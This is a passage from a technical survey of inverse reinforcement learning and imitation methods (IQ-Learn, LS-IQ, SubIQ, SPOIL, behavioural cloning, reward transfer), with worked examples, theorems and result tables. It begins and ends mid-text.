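IQ-Learn's penalty contains the next state, so unlike weight decay, it discourages Q-functions in which neighbouring states have very different values without good reason. Each state's data therefore influence the estimates for its neighbours. In the offline objective, gamma appears only in the penalty, so changing gamma tests this effect directly. When Garg and colleagues did this on CartPole with one trajectory, training was stable with gamma at 0.99, but the learner's returns fell sharply as training went on with gamma at zero.

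Online data can help more because they include states that the expert never visited. Garg and colleagues built a small example in which an action sometimes leads to a state missing from the only demonstration. From there, one action returns to the expert's usual route. A cloned policy had no data from that state to learn the right action and earned 54 out of 100 on average. Online IQ-Learn discovered where the actions lead and earned 100.

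This is consistent with Kang's result, which assumes exact averages over the expert's behaviour. A short log misses many of the states the expert could visit, and online data supply the transitions needed to find a way back from those states. But online data still don't show how much the expert values each state.

Restricting the class of Q-functions can also determine the levels. Suppose that a learner assumes a driver's Q-value is always -w times the distance left to the destination after the turn. Adding an arbitrary number to the Q-values at one junction would take the Q-function outside this class. The driver's choices determine w, and w determines the value of every junction. But if the driver also cares about traffic, the assumption is false and the levels will be wrong, and the choices at any one junction may not reveal the error.

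### LS-IQ: bounded rewards and the end of an episode

The ratio d_pi/d_E in the formula for the learned reward has no upper limit. If lambda is 0.5 and the policy visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the expert, the reward there is -99. Such extreme rewards make training unstable, so Garg and colleagues penalised squared rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data in their continuous-control experiments, although their theory covered only the penalty on the expert's data.

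Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, work out what this change does. When the two sources have equal weight, the best reward for a given policy is

r(s,a) = (1/c) × [d_E(s,a) - d_pi(s,a)] / [d_E(s,a) + d_pi(s,a)],

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This always lies between -1/c and 1/c. With c at 1, the reward in the example above is -0.98 instead of -99.

The objective is also provably equivalent, apart from an entropy term, to a regression that pushes the implied reward towards 1/c on the expert's data and towards -1/c on the learner's. The scale of the Q-function therefore depends on c, which the user chooses. The regression targets are labels for who took the action. SQIL, an older imitation method, uses such labels explicitly, with a reward of 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the learner's.

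Al-Hafez and colleagues' method, LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning), makes several repairs based on this result.

IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode. This can encourage the learner to end episodes early if its rewards are mostly negative. LS-IQ assumes that the label reward continues forever, which gives the absorbing state a value of 1/[c(1 - gamma)] in the expert's data and the negative of that in the learner's, or 100 and -100 when c is 1 and gamma is 0.99. In a test where the learner had to reach a target without touching a zone that ended the episode, it did not consistently reach the target with IQ-Learn's rule but did with LS-IQ's.

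LS-IQ trains the Q-value of every state-action pair in the expert's data towards the same fixed target, 1/[c(1 - gamma)]. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this target biases the result towards the expert's data and that they justify it only by intuition, but using it improved performance considerably.

With a penalty on the learner's data, the softmax of Q is no longer the exact best response. LS-IQ can train an extra network to correct for this, but doing so made little difference in practice.

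LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn, SQIL and two adversarial methods on six simulated robots, using 1 to 25 demonstrations. It performed about as well when the demonstrations contained only states, with a separate network trained to infer the missing actions.

These repairs improve imitation but move the Q-function further from the expert's values. If nothing happens after an episode ends, the true value of the final state is zero, not 100 or -100. The fixed target is the same for a patient who is nearly well and one who is critically ill, if the expert treated both. This rule's success suggests that good imitation on these tasks doesn't require accurate values.

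### Ranked demonstrations from weaker experts

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SubIQ*, change what the penalty pulls the reward towards. They assume that the learner has a few expert demonstrations and many more from weaker demonstrators, sorted into levels of skill. Their method first learns a reference reward from this ranking. It makes trajectories from higher levels likely to have larger total rewards, and gives state-action pairs within a level similar rewards. It then trains a Q-function with the penalty

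E[(r_Q(s,a) - reference reward)^2]

in place of IQ-Learn's penalty on r_Q^2.

With this penalty, the softmax of Q may no longer be the best response to Q. Hoang and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the objective. The softmax is the best response under this bound, and the bound is concave for non-negative Q-functions. They also add a term that lowers Q-values, because the method was highly unstable offline without it.

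The table gives scores on five of their nine tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert. The first two are robot-arm tasks with only 100 expert transitions, and the last three involve simulated robots that walk or run. IQ-Learn used only the expert data because adding the weaker data made it perform worse.

| Task | IQ-Learn | Matching the demonstrators only | Reference reward only | SubIQ |
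|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 26.3 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Slide | 0.1 | 39.1 | 36.6 | 42.8 |
| Walker | 0.1 | 71.3 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| Cheetah | -3.4 | 7.8 | 46.8 | 68.1 |
| Humanoid | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 68.1 |

On Humanoid, the method works only when both parts are combined. Reducing the amount of weaker data lowered performance substantially.

Unlike IQ-Learn's preference for small rewards, the ranking is evidence about the reward. It shows that some behaviour is worse than the expert's, including behaviour in places the expert never went, but it provides little information about the level of each state. If two long trajectories start in the same state, potential shaping barely changes the difference between their discounted totals, so rewards with very different levels can rank the trajectories the same way. In SubIQ, the levels depend heavily on another preference, that rewards within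 a skill level should be similar.

### Faster learning with a penalty

A penalty can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues study an algorithm that penalises squared rewards on both the expert's and the learner's data, as LS-IQ does, and penalises policies that stray from a reference policy. They prove that with N expert trajectories and K episodes of the learner's own, the error falls roughly as 1/K + 1/N. At this rate, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many at the more common rate of 1/sqrt(N).

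The squared penalty contributes to this speed by giving the objective a curved peak, so a small sampling error moves the highest-scoring reward only a little. If the peak were flat, many rewards would score almost equally well, and the same error could move the highest-scoring one a long way.

The theorem covers Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, not IQ-Learn. Their algorithm keeps separate function classes for the reward and the Q-function, adds exploration bonuses and works on tasks with a fixed number of steps. They say that IQ-Learn and LS-IQ motivated their regulariser but address a different question. The theorem also holds the strength of the penalties fixed and measures error in the penalised objective. In the one-state example, an equally fast guarantee for IQ-Learn would quickly bring the learner to a policy that takes the first action 68 per cent of the time, whereas the expert takes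 it 80 per cent of the time.

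## Learning from the worst-case Q-function

A learner can perform as well as the expert without recovering the expert's values. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) instead uses Q^pi, the Q-function of the learner's own policy pi under the true reward. This function is also unknown, so the paper's method, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), looks for a policy that would do nearly as well as the expert under any Q-function in a chosen class.

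### The performance-difference lemma

Let J be a policy's expected return multiplied by 1 - gamma, so that it lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. The performance-difference lemma states that

J(expert) - J(pi) = E_E[Q^pi(s,a) - Q^pi(s,pi)].

Here E_E averages over the expert's discounted state-action pairs, and Q^pi(s,pi) is the average of Q^pi(s,.) under the learner's action probabilities. The difference in brackets is what the learner would gain by taking the expert's action once before returning to its own policy.

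The proof takes two lines. Since Q^pi(s,pi) is V^pi(s), the Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = [Q^pi(s,a) - V^pi(s)] + [V^pi(s) - gamma E[V^pi(s')]].

The left-hand side averages to J(expert) over the expert's data, and the last bracket averages to (1 - gamma) E[V^pi(s_0)] = J(pi) by the Bellman-flow identity. The proof does not require the expert to be optimal, well informed or consistent over time.

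In the earlier example of a driver at two junctions, the left road and the better exit on the right each earn 1. If the expert always turns left and the learner chooses at random at both junctions, turning left is worth 0.9 to the learner and turning right 0.45. The learner's average is therefore 0.675, which is 0.225 less than the expert's value before normalisation. The expert never reaches the second junction, but the learner's mistakes there still count because they lower the value of turning right.

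The learner can't evaluate Q^pi without the reward, but it can evaluate

L(pi,Q) = E_E[Q(s,a) - Q(s,pi)]

for any candidate Q. If the class of candidates contains Q^pi, the largest value of L(pi,Q) over the class is at least as large as the true shortfall. A policy that keeps this maximum below epsilon therefore loses at most epsilon. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes both terms of L equally, so the level of value in each state, which demonstrations can't reveal, has no effect here.

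### The critic and the actor

SPOIL starts with a policy that chooses uniformly at random and repeats two updates for K rounds:

1. **Critic.** Find the Q-function in the class that maximises L(pi,Q), estimated from the log.
2. **Actor.** Multiply the probability of each action by exp(eta Q(s,a)), where eta is a learning rate, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

It then returns one of the K policies, chosen at random.

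The critic's update has a closed form when every Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, theta · phi(s,a), with a limit B on the length of theta. Let g be the average features of the expert's actions minus the average features of the policy's actions in the same states. Then L is theta · g, and the theta that maximizes it is B g/||g||, the longest allowed vector in the direction of g. The actor needs to store only the running sum of these vectors.

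We can apply the updates to the earlier machine-owner example, where the machine is good 3/7 of the time in the long run. Each state-action pair has its own feature, B is 2, and eta is 1. The entry of g for keeping a good machine is 3/7 × (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.129. The length of g is 0.199, so the critic's value for this pair is 2 × 0.129/0.199 = 1.29.

| State and action | Owner's probability | First Q-function | Updated policy | Second Q-function |
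|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.93 | -0.74 |
| Good, replace | 0.20 | -1.29 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Worn, keep | 0.40 | -0.57 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| Worn, replace | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.76 | -1.21 |

The first update overshoots, so the second Q-function reverses every preference, even though the owner's preferences haven't changed. This happens because the critic's output depends on the current policy. It gives high values to actions that the policy takes too rarely and low values to those it takes too often. If the policy matched the owner exactly, g would be zero and every Q-function in the class would score the same, so the critic's output would contain no information about the owner's state-action values.

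With linear features, SPOIL is closely related to behavioural cloning. For a softmax policy with the same features, the derivative of log pi(a|s) with respect to the weights is phi(s,a) minus the policy's average features in s. The average of this derivative over the logged data equals g. Linear SPOIL therefore performs gradient ascent on the same likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises for a softmax policy, in steps of fixed length. Its theorem is still informative because it doesn't require the expert to follow such a policy.

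### How many demonstrations SPOIL needs

Moulin and colleagues' two theorems bound the expected loss in J. Both assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a class that contains the Q-function of every policy.

- **Linear classes.** Apart from logarithmic factors, d/((1 - gamma)^2 epsilon^2) state-action pairs are enough for a loss of at most 5 epsilon.
- **General classes.** A loss of order epsilon requires about log |A| × log N/((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^4) pairs. N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely.

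Halving epsilon therefore takes four times as much data in the linear case and sixteen times as much in the general case. If epsilon instead measures the loss in the ordinary return, which isn't multiplied by 1 - gamma, the power of 1/(1 - gamma) rises to 4 in the linear case and 8 in the general case.

The proof splits the loss into the actor's regret and an estimation error. By the lemma, the average loss of the K policies is the average of L(pi_k,Q^pi_k). Replacing L with its estimate from the log changes this average by at most the estimation error. The critic chooses Q_k to maximize the estimate over the whole class, so Q_k scores at least as high as Q^pi_k. Switching back to the true L again adds at most the estimation error.

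What remains is the average of L(pi_k,Q_k). This is the actor's regret, or how much higher the expert's choices would have scored against the same sequence of Q-functions. The exponential update keeps it below

sqrt(2 log |A| / K) / (1 - gamma)

for any sequence of Q-functions with values up to 1/(1 - gamma), including one that swings back and forth as in the table. Bringing this term below 0.1 for the machine, with a gamma of 0.5, takes 555 rounds and a learning rate of 0.025, far smaller than the one used above.

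The estimation error explains the difference between the theorems. The policies depend on the log, so the error bound must hold for every policy the updates could produce. In the linear case, K weight vectors sum to a single vector of d numbers. In a general class, the sum of K functions may lie outside the class, so the bound must allow for K separate functions. With n samples, the error scales as sqrt(K/n). Since K is proportional to 1/epsilon^2, n must grow as 1/epsilon^4. Moulin and colleagues leave open whether a different method could do better.

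### AdVIL and IQ-Learn

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues had already derived the same objective from the same lemma in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021). Their method, AdVIL, takes simultaneous gradient steps on the Q-function and the policy, with larger steps for the Q-function. In robot simulations, it matched behavioral cloning and ValueDICE on most tasks, with about a tenth of the computation ValueDICE needed.

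Their theory assumes an approximate solution has been found and bounds how much return it can lose. If Q-functions are rescaled to a fixed range and the worst average error per step is epsilon, the loss over T steps can be of order epsilon T^2. For example, suppose a walker has a 10 per cent chance of stepping off a cliff at the first of 100 steps, and loses 1 unit of return for every step spent at the bottom. The error averaged over the steps is only 0.001, but the expected loss is 10, or 0.001 × 100^2. The theory doesn't give the number of demonstrations needed to make epsilon small. SPOIL's proof does, but it requires the critic to find the best Q-function in every round, which AdVIL's gradient steps don't ensure.

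Moulin and colleagues also show that IQ-Learn's objective becomes L once its entropy bonus and reward penalty are removed. The difference is in the order of the search. IQ-Learn finds the best policy for each Q-function and then adjusts the Q-function. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy takes the highest-valued action, which leaves the score

E_E[Q(s,a) - max over b of Q(s,b)].

This score is never positive, and a Q-function that is zero everywhere attains the maximum of zero. Every policy is then a best response, so the solution gives no information about how to act. The score is also hard to optimise because the best policy can change abruptly when the ranking of two actions changes. SPOIL instead finds the worst Q-function for each policy, so a poor policy has a high worst-case loss, which the actor can reduce gradually.

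### What behavioural cloning can guarantee

The strongest guarantees for cloning assume that a known class of policies contains the expert's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study a learner that picks the policy with the highest likelihood from a finite class Pi. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 - delta the loss in return is at most

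8 R log(2|Pi|/delta) / n,

where n is the number of trajectories. To lose at most a tenth of R with 95 per cent confidence, a class of 1,000 policies requires about 850 trajectories and a class of a million requires 1,400.

The length of the trajectories doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, although earlier analyses suggested that errors compound as trajectories get longer. The proof bounds the chance that the learner and the expert ever choose differently during a trajectory. Until their first disagreement they see the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's log is enough to bound it.

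If the expert chooses at random, the loss shrinks only as 1/sqrt(n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the values of the expert's own choices vary. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a similar lower bound on the number of demonstrations, which grows as the variance of the expert's return divided by epsilon^2, even if the learner can also act in the environment.

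We can compare these results with SPOIL's by treating 1/(1 - gamma) as the length of a task, H. For the ordinary return with a random expert, cloning needs roughly H^2 log |Pi| / epsilon^2 trajectories, while linear SPOIL needs d H^4 / epsilon^2 samples. When gamma is 0.95, H^2 is 400, so by these bounds SPOIL has the advantage only if d is several hundred times smaller than log |Pi|. Both are upper bounds, so either method may need less data in practice.

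When the policy class doesn't contain the expert, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives an efficient version of cloning, but some error remains no matter how much data is used. This error is proportional to H times the squared distance between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the closest one in the class. In the worst case, efficient algorithms are unlikely to improve substantially on that factor of H.

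The number of demonstrations needed can also be an obstacle. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies a case where the expert answers every question correctly and the learner's class contains a policy that is also always correct, but with different answers. The number of demonstrations must then grow with the largest ratio of that policy's probability of giving an answer to the expert's. For example, if a language model can represent only a solution method that its teacher uses once in 1,000 answers, this ratio can be 1,000.

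A policy can fit the expert's actions poorly and still earn a good return. Moulin and colleagues describe a single state with five actions, whose features run from -2 to 2 and whose rewards are proportional to the features. The expert takes one of the two extreme actions 94 per cent of the time. A softmax policy that is linear in the feature can favour only one end, so it can't come close to the expert, and existing bounds for cloning leave a large error. But the expert and a uniformly random policy both have an average feature of zero, so they earn the same return whatever the constant of proportionality is. SPOIL starts with this uniform policy, which is already good enough. Maximum-likelihood cloning with the linear softmax class would find the same policy, so the example shows a weakness in the bounds for cloning rather than in cloning itself.

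### Simple environments and simple experts

SPOIL replaces the assumption about the expert with one about the environment. Its function class must contain Q^pi for every policy, or at least for every policy the updates could produce. A full table of Q-values always meets this condition, but then d is the number of state-action pairs. A small class does so only if the environment has a simple structure, such as rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in the same few features.

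This requirement is weaker than requiring a known policy class when the environment is simple and the expert is complicated. For example, if a driver's route depends on the weather, the radio and the previous day's trips, a policy class that contains the driver's policy may have to be very large, but the values of different routes may still depend on only a few features of the roads.

The opposite case is an expert who walks through a maze by always keeping a hand on the right-hand wall. A tiny policy class contains this expert's policy, but the Q-functions of all policies depend on the layout of the whole maze. Cloning is the better choice in this case, and Moulin and colleagues accept that neither method is best for every problem.

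Using a richer function class does not always make SPOIL's premise hold. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes that premise as a closure condition. Adding functions to the class lets the updates produce more policies, whose Q-functions the class must then also contain.

### Experiments with SPOIL

Moulin and colleagues first tested SPOIL in a randomly generated environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features, where a full table of state-action values would have 500,000 entries. One expert followed a softmax policy with 7 weights, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL performed well with both. Cloning did much worse with the second expert, even though its policy class contained that expert.

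The cloned network gave the recorded actions a probability of almost 1, so poor optimisation wasn't the cause. The network seems to have memorised the log. The result is good evidence for using the 7 features instead of a large network, but it doesn't show that cloning is at fault, since a cloned softmax policy could use the same features.

They then ran a neural-network version on CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, with demonstrations thinned out as in IQ-Learn's offline tests. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning and a fourth method, P2IL. SPOIL, IQ-Learn and P2IL updated their policies in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss used to train the Q-function.

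The theorems don't cover this version, which replaced the critic's search for the worst Q-function with a single gradient step and the exponential weights with an update from soft Q-learning. The comparison also used the best policy each method found during training. A learner without access to the true reward would have to choose a policy another way.

### When the class contains only the expert's values

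The premise would be much easier to satisfy if the class had to contain only Q^E, the Q-function of the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 but doubted that it would work. Viano and colleagues prove that including Q^E isn't enough for a learner with a fixed log. They construct two-step tasks and a class of two Q-functions, one of which is always the expert's. Any offline method still needs on the order of X/epsilon trajectories in the worst case, where X is the number of states.

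Methods that turn Q-values directly into a policy can fail even with unlimited data. In the two-junction example, the expert always turns left at the first junction, although turning right has the same value under Q^E because the expert would then take the better exit at the second junction. Suppose the class contains two Q-functions that both include this tie but differ on which exit is better. No trip in the log passes through the second junction, so the learner can't tell which Q-function is correct. A softmax policy based on either one turns right half the time. For at least one of the two possible Q^E, it then takes the wrong exit at least half the time, so the learner loses at least a quarter of the expert's return however many trips it observes.

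SPOIL's stronger assumption prevents this failure. It would require the class to also contain the Q-function of the learner that chooses at random, under which turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right 0.45. Unlike Q^E, this function accounts for the learner's own mistakes at the unfamiliar junction. The critic could use it to show that turning right is worse, and the actor would learn to turn left.

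A class that contains the true reward cannot replace one that contains Q^E, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Viano and colleagues show that a learner who knows the exact reward but not the transitions can still need on the order of X/epsilon rounds, even if it can act in the environment and query the expert.

Q^E is sufficient if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states that the learner will reach. SPOIL's guarantee then still holds, but with an extra factor that grows with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient for general classes. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to obtain in practice.

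The other change is to ask the expert what it would do in the states that the learner visits. The performance-difference lemma also works in reverse:

J(expert) - J(pi) = E_pi[Q^E(s,expert) - Q^E(s,pi)].

The average is now over the learner's states, and the unknown function is Q^E instead of Q^pi. Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, finds the worst candidate for Q^E and improves the policy one time step at a time, so earlier choices have already fixed the states at each step. Like SPOIL, it needs on the order of 1/epsilon^4 expert answers for general classes.

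Values can be far simpler than the policy that produces them. In one of Viano and colleagues' examples, the expert chooses its action based on a single hidden bit, which it must decode from an n-bit observation. A policy class that contains every such expert needs at least 2^n - n - 1 bits to describe, which is more than a million when n is 20, whereas a single two-dimensional class contains all of their Q-functions. The expert is hard to represent even though acting well is easy, since always taking the same action is optimal.

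In experiments on four control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 neurons in each layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. The offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and the interactive ones received 10 rounds of expert answers. With 64 neurons, cloning and DAgger, an interactive form of cloning, did well on every task. Both got worse as the networks shrank, but OVI performed well even with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on CartPole and Acrobot. We would expect this if small networks can represent the expert's Q-function more easily than the Q-functions of all the policies the learner might try.

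## Using recovered values to learn rewards and policies

Whether a learner needs the level of value in each state depends on what it does with the Q-function.

| Use | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| Acting in the original environment, by the softmax or argmax of Q | Differences in value within each state |
| Comparing policies in the original environment | Differences, the transitions and the discount factor |
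| Starting or shaping further reinforcement learning | Differences and new experience; levels can affect the speed of learning but not the best policy |
| Choosing or predicting behaviour under new transitions | Differences, levels and the new transitions |

### Acting on the values

Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes neither the softmax nor the argmax. The softmax of Q* reproduces the expert's policy, so it offers no advantage over accurate behavioral cloning. The argmax removes the expert's random variation, but this can make the policy worse, because Q* includes entropy bonuses that a deterministic policy never receives.

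Suppose the left road gives a reward of 1 at the next step, while the right road leads to a junction with 100 exits that all give no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q* is 0.9 for turning left and 0.9 log 100, or 4.14, for turning right. A policy that takes the argmax of Q* always turns right and gets no reward. The softmax expert turns left about 4 per cent of the time, so it gets slightly more reward on average. Planning with log pi as the reward avoids the problem, as before, because turning left then scores -3.28 and turning right scores -4.18.

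### Comparing policies, with confidence intervals

Log pi ranks policies correctly in the original environment, so a learner can use an estimate of it to measure how much better one policy is than another. A flexible classifier usually estimates log pi with some bias. This bias can shrink more slowly than the random error as the dataset grows, which leaves an ordinary confidence interval centred on the wrong value.

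van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction. Write pi_E for the expert's policy and pi for the policy the learner wants to evaluate. The learner first estimates the return of pi with log pi_E as the reward, then adds the averages of two terms over the log:

- rho(s) × [pi(a|s)/pi_E(a|s) - 1], which corrects errors in the estimated log-policy.
- rho(s) × [pi(a|s)/pi_E(a|s)] × [log pi_E(a|s) + gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)], which corrects errors in the value functions Q and V estimated for pi.

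Here rho(s) is the discounted frequency with which pi visits s, divided by how often s appears in the log. The learner replaces all these functions with estimates.

The correction for the value functions is standard when a log contains rewards. The other correction is necessary because the reward is itself an estimate. Suppose pi always takes an action that the expert takes half the time, but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.4. The estimated reward is then too low by log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223. Because the action appears in half of the entries, the correction averages 0.5/0.4 - 1 = 0.25, which reduces the error to 0.027.

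With n independent trajectories, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks as 1/sqrt(n). Its distribution is approximately normal, with the smallest variance that the statistical model allows. This result has several conditions:

- The error in the log-policy must shrink faster than n^(-1/4).
- The error in Q, multiplied by the combined errors in rho and the log-policy, must shrink faster than n^(-1/2).
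- The learner must fit these functions on different trajectories from the ones it averages over.
- Every action must have a probability above some positive minimum.

For 10,000 trajectories, n^(-1/4) is 0.1 and n^(-1/2) is 0.01, so the individual estimates can be fairly rough.

In simulations of that size, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that chooses its own soft-optimal policy. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97 per cent of the time in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. With 2,500 trajectories, they contained it 94 and 90 per cent of the time.

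van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 illness episodes among American employees, who chose each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if no one could see a doctor in the first three days. Removing an option doesn't change where the other options lead, so the shaping terms still cancel and the prediction needs no normalisation. The ban would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by about 0.22 per episode. In a similar analysis of 2,104 couples, removing sterilisation hardly changed the expected number of births, because most of the affected couples switched to temporary contraception.

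With a discount factor of 0.95, the ban on early visits raises the estimated return under log pi by 0.38 (interval 0.29 to 0.47). This return leaves out the entropy bonus, which represents people's private reasons for their choices, so the increase doesn't mean that patients benefit from losing access to a doctor. If we include the bonus, removing an option can never make a soft-optimal agent better off.

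The estimated rewards depend much more on the discount factor than the policy comparison does. Raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the estimated effect of the ban only from 0.38 to 0.41. To estimate rewards, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The same increase in the discount factor then raises the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day of illness from 0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.86.

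### Improving a cloned policy

A learner can also use the log-policy as a reward for further training. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. Fit a policy q to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. Design it to return to a prior policy p, which chooses uniformly, in states far from the data.
2. Fix the reward at alpha × [log q(a|s) - log p(a|s)], where alpha is a temperature.
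3. Starting from q, improve the policy by reinforcement learning with this reward, using new interactions or other data.

Watson and colleagues call this reward "coherent" because q is already optimal for it. The reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in unfamiliar states.

If the clone q is already optimal, further exact training at the same temperature can't improve it. Like log pi, this reward gives every state a soft value of zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer one state to another, and its best policy is q.

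The method has a separate temperature for the refinement stage, and lowering it makes improvement possible. Suppose a robot has two actions in each state and alpha is 1. On the demonstrated route, the clone takes the expert's action 95 per cent of the time, so the reward for that action is log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64. Off the route, the clone chooses at random, so both actions have zero reward, but one leads back to the route. With a refinement temperature near zero and a discount factor of 0.9, following the route forever is worth 6.4. From off the route, going back at once is worth 5.8 and waiting one step first is worth 5.2, so the robot learns to return.

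The robot learns how to return to the route from its new experience, but its incentive to return comes from the decision to give unfamiliar states a reward of zero, not from the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues prove that the coherent reward is a shaped version of the true reward if q is the expert's soft-optimal policy. An expert who left the route would presumably not choose actions at random, as q does there, so the proof doesn't cover unfamiliar states in practice. If an undemonstrated shortcut is better than the route, this reward discourages the robot from using it.

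A lower temperature can also remove the expert's random mistakes, although private shocks may have made some of them sensible.

Watson and colleagues report strong results on simulated control tasks, including tasks with image inputs. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to improve much larger cloned policies on harder tasks.

### The machine under new transitions

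The level of value in each state matters once the transitions change. In the machine example with a discount factor of 0.5, setting either the reward for replacing or the reward for keeping to zero explained the owner's behaviour exactly. If replacements now come from a poor supplier and wear out at once, keeping and replacing a worn machine both lead to a worn machine, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice.

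| | If replacing earns 0 | If keeping earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping a worn machine | 0.144 | 0 |
| Reward for replacing a worn machine | 0 | 0.752 |
| Probability of keeping it, original supplier | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of keeping it, new supplier | 54% | 32% |

The two normalisations even imply different best actions. If keeping truly earns zero, an adviser using the other normalisation will recommend keeping worn machines. Following this advice loses 0.752 per period, or about 1.50 in total after discounting. More demonstrations from the original environment would make both predictions more precise but would not help choose between them. A cloned policy would still predict 40 per cent, which is wrong under both normalisations.

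### Solving for the reward and the new policy together

Even with the correct normalisation, errors in the recovered reward carry over to the new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider a learner with demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary transitions from a target environment. The two environments share a reward function but can differ in transition dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

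The simplest method, which Hao and colleagues call modular, first solves GenPQR's equation for the source reward and then solves the soft Bellman equation in the target environment. If the learner doesn't solve the source equation exactly, the remaining error carries directly into the target reward. Their coupled method solves both equations as a single minimax problem. It searches for a pair of functions, one for each environment, that minimizes the worst weighted violation of the two equations.

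Suppose the estimate of GenPQR's auxiliary function is too high by e(s,a). The recovered reward is then wrong by e(s,a) minus its weighted average over actions in that state. The error also leaves a discrepancy in the source equation that the learner can measure. Near the solution, the coupled method in effect calculates how this discrepancy changes the reward and subtracts that change. Small errors in the auxiliary function therefore cancel, but errors in the estimated transitions remain.

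For finite function classes, Hao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the target Q-function falls at least as fast as 1/sqrt(n1) + 1/sqrt(n2), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of source and target transitions. This rate holds for both methods, with different constants. The bound on lost return is proportional to the square root of that expression, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound also grows as the target temperature falls.

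These guarantees assume that the expert is soft-optimal, its policy is known, the normalisation is correct, and the function classes contain the true functions. The source data must also cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. In the main analysis, the learner therefore can't rely on target data alone to fill a gap in the demonstrations.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The table gives results for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target temperature of 0.05.

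| | Modular | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in the target Q-function | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Mean squared error in state values, all states weighted equally | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Regret (return lost compared with the best policy) | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The coupled method reduced the error in state values by 92 per cent but the regret by only about 2 per cent, so it is much more useful for predicting how well patients would do than for choosing their treatment. A variant that started from the modular solution had the same regret as the coupled method, but its reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method. The recovered reward for each treatment is measured relative to no treatment, so a poor estimate for no treatment makes every reward in that state inaccurate.

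### Pooling many experts

When a train line closes, each commuter finds a new route, often through stations that they have never used. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill the gaps in one person's log with data from other people who act in the same environment but have different rewards. They assume that, for commuter i,

log[pi_i(a|s)/pi_i(a0|s)] = W_i1 phi_1(s,a) + ... + W_ik phi_k(s,a),

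where a0 is a reference action. All commuters share the k functions phi, while the weights W_i belong to one commuter. The learner can estimate the weights from a commuter's choices at familiar stations and the functions from other people's choices elsewhere.

The people who use each station must differ enough in what they care about. Suppose the shared functions describe speed and crowding, but everyone who uses a particular station cares only about speed. The learner then can't estimate how crowding affects choices there, no matter how many trips it observes.

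Pooling also saves computation because GenPQR's reward is linear in log pi, apart from a constant term. The learner can run the regressions once for each shared function and combine the results, instead of repeating them for every person. This shortcut leaves out the denominator of the softmax rule, which isn't a combination of the shared functions. Apart from shaping, the omission amounts to adding -log pi_i(a0|s) to the reward in every state. Tran and colleagues found that the shortcut made little difference in their tests, but their theorem covers only the exact version.

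The theorem bounds the regret by an expression that falls roughly as sqrt(k/n), where n is the total number of decisions, and grows as pooled coverage gets worse. This rate is faster than the fourth-root rate for the coupled method, but the theorem applies only if the learner knows the transitions in both environments. The same normalisation must also hold for everyone. For example, if staying at home is the anchor, it must be worth the same to every commuter in the same state.

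The table shows the correlation between recovered and true rewards in states that an agent had never visited but others had. The tests used 128 simulated agents and 500 decisions from each.

| Environment | Pooled method | GenPQR for each agent separately |
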